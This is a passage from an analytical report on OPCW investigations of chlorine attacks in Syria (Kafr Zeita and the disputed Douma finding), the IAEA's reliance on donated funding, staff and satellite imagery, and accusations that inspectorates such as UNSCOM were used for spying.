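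The team used other images only to support evidence from elsewhere. Hospital videos showed people coughing, drooling and breathing through oxygen masks, but many irritants cause such symptoms, and people could have faked some of them. The team therefore relied more on the chemical tests and medical records. It also gave two toxicologists anonymised accounts from 28 people, to limit bias.

The first social media alert about an attack appeared at 19:17, within the 19:00 to 19:40 period that 18 witnesses gave. But at least 14 witnesses remembered a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, and the sun had set at 18:16. The report does not explain the difference. Some memories had most likely shifted in the years before investigators recorded them. The alert is better evidence of the time because someone posted it that evening.

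Many of the team's contacts came from areas that the government was attacking. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documents abuses, describes itself as a primary source for all five reports (SNHR, 2026). The team does not pay such groups and asks them to ensure that nobody has pressured a witness. Witnesses may still have sympathies that these precautions cannot remove, so the physical evidence mattered a great deal.

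### What changed when Syria cooperated

The team asked Syria's former government for information in June 2024 and received no concrete evidence. After Assad fell that December, the new government promised full access. Team members travelled to Syria in June and September 2025, and officials gave them documents on the second visit. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

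The team still could not visit Kafr Zeita because of security and logistics, and its experts thought little evidence would remain there after nine years and heavy damage. The team therefore built its physical case against the former government almost entirely on evidence it could get without Syria's help.

The documents the new government handed over included the Hama flight records, which did not help the team's case. This suggests that officials had not chosen only documents that incriminated Assad, even though the new government had an interest in seeing its predecessor blamed.

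### Hired experts and permanent staff

The team hired nine outside experts for its Kafr Zeita investigation: a chemist, two toxicologists, a munitions specialist, two experts on impacts and trajectories, two military experts and one specialist in geolocation and open-source research. None had worked on the attack before. A national forensic institute and four OPCW-approved laboratories also contributed. The team's own staff came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, but the report does not give the number of staff or show which analysts, if any, held permanent posts.

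The IAEA's permanent imagery and open-source analysts follow the same sites for years, whereas the OPCW's team ordered images of particular airbases eight years after the attack to answer a specific question. Hiring experts on contract makes sense for investigating a single past attack, since no organisation needs a full-time expert on chlorine in paint. But the OPCW loses some of their knowledge when their contracts end, and because the report does not name them, outsiders cannot judge their qualifications.

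### The suspension and return of Syria's voting rights

In July 2020, three months after the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council told Syria to take a series of steps, which it did not complete. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The OPCW had never punished a member this way before (Newsday).

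Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension of Syria's voting rights largely symbolic. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and Assad's government never did enough to regain the rights.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every step. Member states replaced that condition in November 2025. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) lets the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and adds that this sets no precedent. DW reported that the Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Syria regained its vote because its government had changed and was cooperating, although the work of dealing with the old weapons programme was unfinished.

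Some of that work may also be relevant to the team's findings. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first it had destroyed since 2014. According to SNHR, investigators have recovered bombs of types compatible with those used in the documented attacks. If SNHR is right, the bombs support the Council's earlier inference that Syria's declaration was false.

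## Douma, a contested chemical weapons finding

OPCW inspectors never reached the scene of the attack at Kafr Zeita, but they arrived at Douma, near Damascus, within two weeks of the attack there and took their own samples. The finding they helped produce still became the OPCW's most disputed in Syria, partly because two of its own inspectors objected to it.

### The attack and the first investigation

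In April 2018 Douma was the last opposition-held town in eastern Ghouta. Talks on its surrender failed on 6 April, and heavy bombing resumed. The next evening people reported a chemical attack. Videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder lying over a hole in its roof terrace. The OPCW calls this building Location 2. At Location 4, an empty building nearby, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a large hole in its roof. The armed group that held Douma negotiated its surrender on the morning of 8 April, according to the OPCW (2023). On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response.

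The FFM reached Location 2 on 21 April and Location 4 on 25 April, while Russian military police guarded both. It took 64 samples at the two sites, but it arrived after the burials and had no autopsy records. People had also disturbed the scene. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* notes that a metal frame and fins visible in early videos of the terrace were missing when the inspectors arrived.

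In March 2019 the FFM reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It thought the chemical was probably chlorine gas, possibly from the cylinders, and found no sign of a nerve agent. The FFM could not say who was responsible. But only the government and its allies had aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the sky, there was little doubt that the government's side had dropped them.

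### Henderson's engineering assessment

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked OPCW document by Ian Henderson, an engineer and inspection team leader. He had concluded that both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped. He calculated that a cylinder falling at least 500 metres onto the terrace should have gone through it. He also could not explain how the cylinder at Location 4 could have passed through the hole with its valve intact and then ended up on the bed. Three outside experts hired by the FFM had concluded that falling cylinders could have caused the damage at both sites.

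Henderson gives his account in a signed statement that Russia's UN ambassador circulated (Nebenzia 2020, *Identical letters from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). He says the FFM's team leader refused to accept his report on 26 February 2019. Two days later Henderson left it in the OPCW's secure document registry, and the Director-General's chief of cabinet ordered staff to remove it along with "all traces" of its delivery. The FFM published its own report the next day, without mentioning his. In May, two days after the leak, the OPCW suspended him.

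al-bab's *A leaked document*, a chapter from a website that defends the finding, adds that the registry was not meant for unofficial papers. The team leader had also told Henderson not to contact outsiders, but he recruited university professors anyway. Henderson says he had signed authorisation from the director of the inspectorate. If both accounts are right, his managers had given him conflicting instructions.

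The OPCW's press office first said that Henderson had never belonged to the FFM. The organisation later described him as a liaison officer who had temporarily helped the FFM at some sites. It said the FFM had left out his findings because cylinders placed by hand would point to a culprit, and identifying one was outside the FFM's mandate. This is a weak reason, since the FFM's discussion of cylinders hitting roofs pointed to a culprit just as clearly.

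### The second inspector and the edited draft

The second inspector was Brendan Whelan, the main drafter of the FFM's interim report. In June 2018 he discovered someone had altered the draft without telling the team, and he protested to the then chief of cabinet. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* compares the versions. Without annexes, the first draft had 30 pages, the altered one 16 and the published interim report 11. The final report restored much of the missing material, including the witnesses' accounts and the chemistry of the wood samples.

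Whelan also objected to three phrases in the altered draft:

- that the cylinders were the "likely" source of the chemical;
- that the samples contained "high levels" of chlorinated compounds, when most had only a few parts per billion;
- "reactive chlorine-containing chemical", which he considered technically wrong.

The final report adopted his position on all three, so managers did not simply ignore him. But it did not restore other material that had been cut from the draft. *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, by Robinson, an academic who campaigns for the OPCW to revisit the case, gives the critics' argument at length. Robinson reports that in June 2018 FFM members consulted three German specialists, who thought that rapid collapse with heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. Whelan's draft included this opinion, but the altered draft left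 it out, and the final report did not mention the consultation.

Critics also object to a briefing on 5 July 2018, the day before the interim report came out, at which American officials told the team that a chemical attack had taken place. Robinson regards this as improper influence. The timing was poor, but the interim report did not adopt the American conclusion. It said only that the samples contained chlorinated chemicals and that work was continuing.

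The exclusion of staff is harder to defend. According to Henderson, the "core team" that finished the investigation included only one person who had been to Douma, a paramedic. Henderson asked to meet the three outside experts to compare methods, but managers refused, and one told him that a meeting would "play into the Russian narrative".

In February 2020, the OPCW's inquiry into the leaks reported that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry examined how the documents got out, so it could not settle whether Henderson's calculations or the German specialists were right.

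### The attribution team's investigation

The OPCW's attribution team, the IIT, took up the case in January 2021. It could not enter Syria, and Syria said that an airstrike in June 2021 had destroyed both cylinders, so the team worked from photographs, measurements and fragments. It reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, including new analyses of two of them. It also hired ten experts and specialists, obtained two models of how gas would spread through Location 2, and had replica cylinders dropped onto replica roofs.

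The team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders. Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observers recorded five Mi-8/17s leaving Dumayr between 19:00 and 19:23, and five sightings of Mi-8/17s over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The base is 32 kilometres from Douma, a flight of just under eight minutes at top speed. Of seven bases within range, only Dumayr was active at that hour.

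These records fit the conclusion well. They show that helicopters were overhead at the right time, but not what the helicopters dropped. There is a small inconsistency, because the OPCW also writes that no helicopter left Dumayr between 17:40 and 19:04. As at Kafr Zeita, the evidence about the unit concerns the base's helicopters in general. Several sources told the team that the Tiger Forces had a squadron of at least seven helicopters there. Russian forces shared the base.

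### Could falling cylinders have done the damage?

Henderson's argument about the terrace depends on the height of the drop. Ignoring air resistance, the energy of a falling object is

*E* = *mgh*

where *m* is its mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height. The IIT estimated that a full cylinder with its frame weighed 297 kilograms. From 500 metres it would land with about 1,460 kilojoules, and from 175 metres with about 510, roughly a third as much. The IIT's experts found that a drop from about 175 metres would produce a hole like the one in the terrace. They also pointed out that Henderson had not justified his minimum of 500 metres.

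Henderson's calculation does not rule out an air drop. His assumption about the helicopter's height had some basis, since the team's own simulations for Kafr Zeita put the helicopter at 550 to 800 metres, but a helicopter can fly lower. The cylinder could also have fallen from a greater height and still stopped at the floor if it struck the wall above the terrace first, as the damage the FFM found there suggested.

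At Location 4 the hole was 166 centimetres long. The IIT estimated that the cylinder and frame were 167.5 centimetres long before impact and about 150 afterwards, with the fins bent and the tail torn, so they could have fitted through. Breaking the roof took a speed of at least 50 metres per second, or a drop of about 140 metres. The replica cylinders were dropped from only 16 metres, the height of the nearest taller building above the roof, and did not break through, which rules out a drop from that building.

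One cylinder landed nose-down and the other nearly flat. The IIT's trajectory expert simulated almost 80,000 falls and found that a tiny difference at release could explain the different landings. In one pair of simulations from 175 metres, a cylinder released at an angle of 101 degrees landed flat, and one released at 105 degrees landed nose-down. The same helicopter could therefore have dropped both. But a model this sensitive can reproduce many different landings, so matching the observed ones is only weak evidence that the cylinders fell this way.

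Robinson's best objection concerns the damage to the cylinders. At Location 2, something had bent steel bars in the concrete by more than 90 degrees, yet photographs show little damage to the cylinder's head. Henderson's simulation predicted obvious dents. The IIT says the flattened side and bent fins at Location 4 matched its experts' simulations, but it did not publish a comparison for the head at Location 2. The drop trials could not settle this either, because they never reached the speed of the alleged impact.

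The other weak point is the bed's position, diagonally across the room from the hole. The IIT calls it "conceivable" that the cylinder hit the floor, turned over and bounced onto the bed, and offers a sketch but no calculation of the sideways movement.

The explanation that people placed the cylinders by hand also has problems. The perpetrators would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings during heavy shelling, though empty cylinders would have been lighter. They would also have needed holes of the right size and cylinders with matching damage. An air drop remains the better explanation for both sites together, but the OPCW has not shown publicly how the first cylinder escaped heavier damage or how the second reached the bed.

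### Did chlorine kill the people at Location 2?

The chemical evidence starts with phenols, compounds found in many materials. Chlorine atoms attach to them one at a time, and each addition makes the next harder. According to the IIT's chemist, bleach can add three, but a fourth requires chlorine gas at high concentration. Tetrachlorophenol, which has four, turned up in concrete from the room under the first cylinder and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the second. Samples from the street outside Location 2 had phenols with only one or two chlorine atoms.

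Robinson raises two good objections. The first is that the concrete came from an unnamed third party, although the FFM had taken its own sample from the same room. This matters less because the FFM itself collected the pillow cover and paint. The second is that the FFM's results also list tetrachlorophenol in the tunnel leading to the hospital, well away from the cylinder. The IIT does not address this. The heavy gas might have sunk into the tunnel, but it is hard to see how it could have stayed concentrated enough there to form the compound.

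Other evidence for chlorine does not depend on this compound. A video taken about an hour after the attack shows a white coating on the top of the first cylinder. By the next day, the top was yellow again. The IIT interprets the coating as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal. Spreading bleach around the building would not have produced frost. The metal of the second cylinder was clean on 9 April but had visibly corroded by 25 April. Together these findings make a release of chlorine gas very likely, although chemistry cannot show who released it.

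The number and speed of the deaths are harder to explain. The IIT's two models show lethal gas concentrations on every floor within three minutes. Escape from the third floor became almost impossible after 20 seconds and from the second after 60. The team thinks people climbed from the basement into the gas because the usual advice in a chemical attack was to move to higher ground.

Robinson points out that this does not account for most of the victims. Photographs show 16 bodies in a ground-floor apartment, a few steps from the front door, and four more in the street. Rescuers may have moved some of the bodies before anyone took pictures, but the IIT does not discuss the four in the street or say how concentrated the gas was at ground level.

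The foam is also a problem. Fluid in the lungs can produce it, but the German specialists thought this would take longer than these victims had. The IIT's toxicologist found the accounts consistent with a rapid release of concentrated chlorine. The team supports this with a US government summary of chlorine's effects, but Robinson found that the summary describes deaths after 24 hours, a detail missing from the IIT's quotation.

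Critics have not established another cause of death. Laboratories found no nerve agent, witnesses described no wounds that would suggest the victims had died in the bombing, and the images showed none. Chlorine is still the most likely cause, but without autopsies the OPCW's account of how people died on the ground floor is partly guesswork.

### What the images added

Outside investigators had many of the same videos and photographs as the OPCW, and they published first. Within days Bellingcat had counted at least 34 bodies at Location 2 and judged that a helicopter had probably dropped a chlorine cylinder there. Some medical staff and rescuers suspected a nerve agent because of the victims' symptoms, but the laboratory results later supported Bellingcat's view that the chemical was chlorine.

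In June 2018 Forensic Architecture and *The New York Times* published a three-dimensional model of the terrace. A grid of marks on the cylinder matched a metal mesh lying beside it, and the crumpled frame would have fitted around the cylinder. The FFM later agreed that the cylinder had hit the mesh. The marks are good evidence of an impact but cannot show how far the cylinder fell.

The early images also recorded things that were gone by the time inspectors arrived, such as the frost and the frame. They show the first cylinder's sooty side facing down on 8 April and up three days later, so someone had turned it over. The images were less useful for working out why people died. Bellingcat and Robinson both studied pictures of the foam and reached opposite conclusions.

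### Witnesses after Assad's fall

The FFM interviewed 39 people, whose accounts conflicted. The 13 it met in Damascus, provided by the Syrian authorities, said they had seen no evidence of a chemical attack. The 26 it met in Turkey, many of them introduced by the White Helmets rescue group, generally said there had been one. Robinson complains that the FFM accepted the accounts given in Turkey without explaining why.

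In its 2023 report the OPCW said it had reliable indications that people with knowledge of the attack, including medical staff, had faced threats. In January 2025, a few weeks after Assad fell, three medics who had treated patients in Douma told AFP that his government had forced them to give investigators false testimony. This greatly weakens the Damascus accounts. Some accounts from Turkey also remain doubtful, because those witnesses described symptoms of a nerve agent that laboratories never found. If Dumayr's flight records survive, the new government could also help test the evidence about the helicopters.

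### Recording disagreement

The OPCW says it encourages internal debate and considered all views on Douma. But its March 2019 report did not indicate that an inspector had reached the opposite conclusion about the cylinders, or that specialists had doubted that chlorine caused the deaths. Readers learned of both from leaks, which made ordinary technical disagreements look like a cover-up.

The IIT answered Henderson's assessment point by point almost four years after he submitted it. The FFM could have done much the same in 2019 by printing his argument and its experts' reply side by side in an annex. A panel of former officials and other public figures, including the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, has pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to record differing observations. Nebenzia's letter also includes Henderson's proposal that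 he and the three outside experts defend their work to each other. If they still disagreed, an agreed panel of impartial specialists would judge between them.

Publishing dissent carries risks. An accused government will quote a dissent whatever its quality, and could pressure an inspector into writing one. A poor calculation may also gain credibility by appearing in an official report. An investigation team could limit these risks by deciding at the start who belongs to it, setting a deadline for written objections and having someone outside the team review them before publication. In the Douma investigation, managers could not agree on whether Henderson was a member of the team.

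## Dependence on donated staff, money and imagery

Governments give the IAEA and the OPCW information, lend them staff, pay for particular projects and provide equipment. They also license the companies that sell satellite images. All of this makes the two organisations better at their work, but it also gives some member states influence that others lack.

### How a support programme works

A Member State Support Programme is a national programme that gives the IAEA's safeguards department money, experts, equipment or services outside its regular budget. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA worked with 23 states and the European Commission on 281 tasks in 28 technical areas. Fifteen of the 23 are Western countries. The others are Argentina, Brazil, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

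The department first asks its divisions what they need. Managers rank the answers by five criteria, including urgency and whether the benefit justifies the cost. The IAEA says the department then draws up a two-year programme of specific activities for donors to support. Each donor decides what to provide. Officials from the department and the donors meet to discuss current and proposed tasks, and track them in shared software.

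The American programme dates from 1977, according to *U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017), a procedure paper from SSTS, the US government committee that oversees the programme. The International Safeguards Project Office (ISPO) at Brookhaven National Laboratory gives the committee technical advice and handles administration. Brookhaven lists five staff at ISPO. ISPO also has a liaison office in Vienna, attached to the US mission, which regularly sends information about the programme's tasks to the United States.

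The gifts vary widely:

- The United States supplied a system that measures the enrichment and uranium-235 content of cylinders at enrichment plants.
- Germany provided software for a handheld radiation detector, and Australia provided software for a robot that checks spent fuel under water.
- Member states let IAEA staff train at their nuclear plants. Of the 78 staff courses in the year to June 2025, 34 took place outside Vienna.
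- Donors supplied most of the satellite images that the agency used after Japan's 2011 earthquake.

Some donors also pay for staff. Member states pay the salaries of "cost-free experts" employed by the IAEA. ISPO's newsletter *July 2006 Liaisons* (2006) gives their initial term as two years and advertises three such posts, including one in imagery analysis and one in finding weaknesses in computer systems.

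### How much of the money is voluntary

According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extrabudgetary money in 2023. Donors therefore supplied about 15 per cent of the total. The share of donated support may well be higher, because donations in kind, such as a week's use of an enrichment plant for training, do not necessarily appear in the accounts as money.

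Some work depends much more heavily on donors. In August 2025 the IAEA put the cost of applying Iran's additional protocol and checking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year. Extrabudgetary contributions covered €4.6 million of this, or 44 per cent.

The agency's summary for 2023 does not break the €28 million down by donor. The United States has long been a major donor. FAS, a US scientists' organisation, quoted the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, as saying in 2012 that American programmes gave the safeguards department more than $25 million a year in money and in kind. That figure is old and includes gifts in kind, so it does not show the American share of the 2023 total. The EU (2026) calls its support "considerable" but gives no amount.

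Voluntary contributions to an OPCW trust fund for Syria missions have helped pay for both the FFM and the IIT. The donors include Western governments that had accused Syria of chemical attacks before the IIT reported. A government that had already rejected the IIT's mandate could also object to its funding, although the funding does not show that donors influenced the findings.

### Withdrawn support and late payments

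Donors can stop giving at any time. The IAEA reported that voluntary contributions to the agency as a whole fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent, in 2024. As of August 2025, pledges for the Iran work covered costs only until the end of January 2026.

There is no well-documented case of safeguards work stopping because a donor withdrew. Several programmes have lasted for decades, and Australia's turned 45 in 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Short pledges may do more damage through their effect on staffing. An imagery analyst needs years to learn what nuclear plants look like, but a manager with only two years of funding cannot offer long-term jobs.

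Moving an activity into the regular budget protects it from a donor's change of mind, but not from members that pay their compulsory contributions late. The IAEA reported that members took longer to pay these assessed contributions in 2023, causing "unprecedented liquidity challenges" and making it harder to plan. Under the agency's Statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years of contributions, so it can pay many months late without that penalty.

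### Who chooses the work

Donors choose which of the IAEA's requests to fund, so they can affect what the agency is able to examine. For 2025, it listed €160.8 million of operational activities across all its departments that had no regular funding and needed donors, about a fifth of its planned total.

Canada, for example, set aside $2 million for monitoring Iran in 2025. The Board had already approved this work, so Canada was not choosing which country the agency monitored. It would be more worrying if a donor paid for extra images of a rival that the agency had no particular reason to watch, but no such case is publicly known.

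Neglect would be harder to detect, because a proposed tool that would mainly help to find hidden work in countries friendly to the donors might just go unfunded. The agency's 2025 safeguards report counts the tasks donors supported but not the requests they turned down. A list of refused requests would let other members see whether there was a pattern.

The Canadian grant also shows how donations can make the agency look biased. Global Affairs Canada's *Ongoing monitoring of Iran by the International Atomic Energy Agency* names two expected results. One, information for the Director General's reports, is a normal purpose for verification. The other is "constrained ability for Iran to develop nuclear weapons". Canada may only have meant that inspections deter a state from building a bomb, but Iran could quote that line as evidence that inspectors were working towards a donor's goal, even if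 the money did not change any findings.

### Whom a cost-free expert works for

Cost-free experts, like other IAEA staff, may not take instructions from governments, but their incentives are less clear. An expert who expects to return to a national laboratory after two years has reason to please its managers, and will go back knowing what they learned in Vienna.

An American memo from the late 1970s shows that at least one donor expected to benefit. Gossick, the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that the commission would soon provide two experts, one full-time and one part-time, to the IAEA section that evaluated how well safeguards were working. They would have a "privileged position" in a "highly sensitive area" of considerable interest to the commission. In the next paragraph he said his staff would continue trying to obtain information about how safeguards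 were applied.

The commission had a legitimate interest, because it licensed American nuclear exports and needed to know whether safeguards on them worked. The memo does not say that the experts would pass on confidential information, and there is no well-documented case of a cost-free expert doing so. It is also almost 50 years old, but it shows that a donor could see seconding an expert as a way to gain access as well as to help the agency. The IAEA could reduce the risk by keeping donated staff away from the files on their own country and its rivals, though a small imagery team might then have too few people for the work.

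### Who can cut off satellite images

The IAEA says it had contracts with about 20 imagery providers in 2014 and has since added new data services. Having many suppliers protects the agency if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices. It offers less protection against government restrictions, because several suppliers may resell images from the same satellites or hold licences from the same country.

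A company needs a licence to operate an imaging satellite, and the licensing state can limit what the company photographs or sells, a power known as shutter control. A government can also ask informally for such limits, and a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse.

In March 2025, while pausing intelligence support to Ukraine, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a US government portal for commercial images, run by the American company Maxar. It restored access later that month. The suspension covered images that the US government had bought, and Maxar kept selling to its other customers. A user who relies on a donor's account can therefore lose access suddenly, while one with its own contract may keep it.

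The restrictions during the 2026 Iran war went further because they affected what companies supplied to their own customers. Planet began withholding images in April at the US government's request, but SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the company had restored its Middle East imagery. The problem was in the news again by November, so either the restoration was partial or a second round of restrictions followed.

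*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported a *New York Times* finding that the US administration was putting new pressure on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. The article included a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so the company had not withheld all its images of the region. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) reported that newspapers had been getting fewer and poorer images since the war began. It quoted a journalist at *The Economist* who said American pressure had slowed the release of images and in some cases limited it.

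According to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), Washington feared that Iran would use the images to attack American troops. That is a serious reason, but the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use such images to assess harm to civilians. The restrictions made damage to American bases harder to document too, whether or not Washington intended this.

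It is not publicly known whether the restrictions affected the IAEA. A European company was still photographing the Isfahan tunnels in April, so the agency could probably buy some sharp images. Planet may also have exempted certain customers, but neither it nor the agency appears to have said so.

Losing frequent images would matter most at places like the Isfahan tunnels, where analysts are looking for brief movements. If the number of images of an entrance fell from three a day to one, the chance of photographing a truck that stays for two hours would fall from 23 to 8 per cent. Over ten such visits on different days, the chance of photographing at least one truck would fall from 93 to 58 per cent.

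The seven-week gap in sharp commercial images of Dair Alzour in 2007 may have been an earlier case, but nobody has shown that a government caused it.

### What donations make possible

The strongest argument for donations is that the IAEA cannot buy some of what it receives. Only states with nuclear plants can let inspectors practise in them, and much of the relevant expertise is in national laboratories. Donations also let the agency try a new technique before spending its own money on it. British, German and Swedish studies, for example, helped it prepare for its satellite imagery unit.

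Donated expertise can even make the agency look less biased if it comes from enough countries. Russian and Brazilian experts helped standardise the agency's acquisition path analysis, although both governments had questioned the state-level concept. Critics would have found it easier to dismiss a method developed only by American laboratories.

Donations are more troubling when they pay for routine work on disputed countries. Any competent laboratory can test a donated radiation detector, but it is much harder for outsiders to check an analyst's decision about which building to watch. There is therefore more reason to pay for analysts' work from the regular budget.

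### Ways to reduce the dependence

The agency plans to make donations steadier. In January 2026 it proposed asking some governments for sustained funding in areas such as training and laboratories. It also wants to attract new donors and is considering a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from companies. Longer commitments would help with staffing, but corporate gifts could create new conflicts of interest if a satellite company both donated images and competed for the agency's contracts.

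The regular budget could cover all routine imagery. At an assumed average price of €2,000 per image, the 1,768 images acquired in 2023 would have cost about €3.5 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the regular safeguards budget. Analysts and data subscriptions would add to that cost.

Politics is a bigger obstacle than the price. The biggest contributors have long resisted budget growth above inflation, and many developing countries want more money for peaceful nuclear technology. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards took "most" of the regular budget and left technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. In fact safeguards took the equivalent of about 39 per cent of members' assessed contributions in 2023, but other countries also want more spent on cooperation.

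Regular funding would not stop a government from restricting sales, so the agency also needs suppliers licensed by different states, preferably states unlikely to impose the same restrictions at the same time. The European image of Isfahan in April shows the benefit. Using Chinese or Russian images would make the agency more independent, but Western governments might question their authenticity, just as Iran questions pictures from Israel. The agency could answer some of those doubts by comparing images from rival countries. It should also store its own copies of important images, because it could lose access to a supplier's online catalogue.

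Public European satellite data offer a useful check on images from other sources. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how *The Washington Post* documented damage at 15 American military sites while American companies were withholding pictures. The newspaper found 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Sentinel-2 pixels are 10 metres across at best, so they can confirm that a large building has burned or that someone has buried a tunnel entrance, but they are too coarse to identify a truck. The newspaper still needed sharp pictures from Iran, which had an obvious interest in choosing which damage to show.

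With its own satellite, the agency could photograph any site without asking a company, and show the pictures to the Board. But a single satellite passes over each place too rarely. Kelevitch notes that Turkey's Göktürk-1, which has 0.7-metre pixels, can photograph places in Turkey about once every two days. At that rate, the chance of catching a truck that stays for two hours is about 4 per cent. The agency would also need a state to license and launch the satellite. If the satellite cost €100 million, which is probably too low for the sharpest kind, the same money would buy about 28 years of images at the assumed price and the 2023 rate.

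## Spying accusations and the protection of confidential information

Governments that lend staff and equipment to an inspectorate can also use them to spy. American intelligence did so in Iraq in the 1990s through UNSCOM, the UN commission that worked alongside the IAEA there. Iran now accuses the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Israel, but the evidence it has published is much weaker than the evidence in the UNSCOM case.

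### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of the two American eavesdropping operations. From 1996, inspectors used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons material. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, to provide scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks.

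The same units guarded Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. Press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that in January 1999 US officials acknowledged receiving intelligence through the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspectors' work.

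*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) described a second operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system covered more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and for years inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid extra antennas inside the relay stations and placed some stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications network.

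The antennas picked up microwave signals between commanders and their troops. These signals travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them. The intercepted signals were useful to American military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons. US officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and had thought discovery unlikely.

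The United States has admitted the first operation, and the second very probably happened, although the evidence for it is incomplete. Gellman relied on classified documents and unnamed officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny his story. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But UNSCOM's technicians had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes flew over, and US spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials.

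The inspections had ended before the revelations. Iraq banned them in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the American and British air strikes. But the affair made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spying, and a week before Gellman's article a US spokesman had dismissed such charges as material for Iraqi propaganda.

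Butler, who was already facing criticism, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In March a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, the former IAEA Director General. Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002.

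### How far the IAEA was different

Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) how the IAEA and UNSCOM differed. UNSCOM's teams travelled through an American base in Bahrain, where they received briefings before an inspection and reported on it afterwards. The IAEA did not use the base. Its inspectors were international civil servants, whereas some of UNSCOM's came from intelligence services and worked for both UNSCOM and those services. Blix said the IAEA would never have tolerated this "if we had known it". The IAEA might not have known, since UNSCOM itself did not know what its American technicians were doing.

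The IAEA was not completely separate from American intelligence in Iraq. Ekeus told Gellman about a controversial inspection in 1991 whose American leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington, a practice he then stopped. He probably meant the IAEA inspection that September, which had an American chief and deputy and whose team Iraqi forces held in a Baghdad car park. However, there is no evidence that anyone hid listening equipment in the IAEA's instruments.

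### Iran's accusations in June 2025

Iran's Fars news agency made the most serious accusation on 10 June 2025, two days before the Board found Iran in noncompliance. Citing an unnamed Iranian intelligence source, it said the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, Iran had supposedly learned this from a large collection of secret Israeli documents.

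Iranian media published some of the documents that week. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), they included records of meetings between Rafael Grossi and Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's envoy to the agency, and a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016. But in 2016 Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and ambassadors routinely meet each other. He did not become Director General until December 2019.

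Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described the first documents as mainly the Israeli envoy's personal correspondence. The Jerusalem Post noted that others were public records of Grossi's visits. Both outlets are Israeli, but readers could check their descriptions against the documents Iran published.

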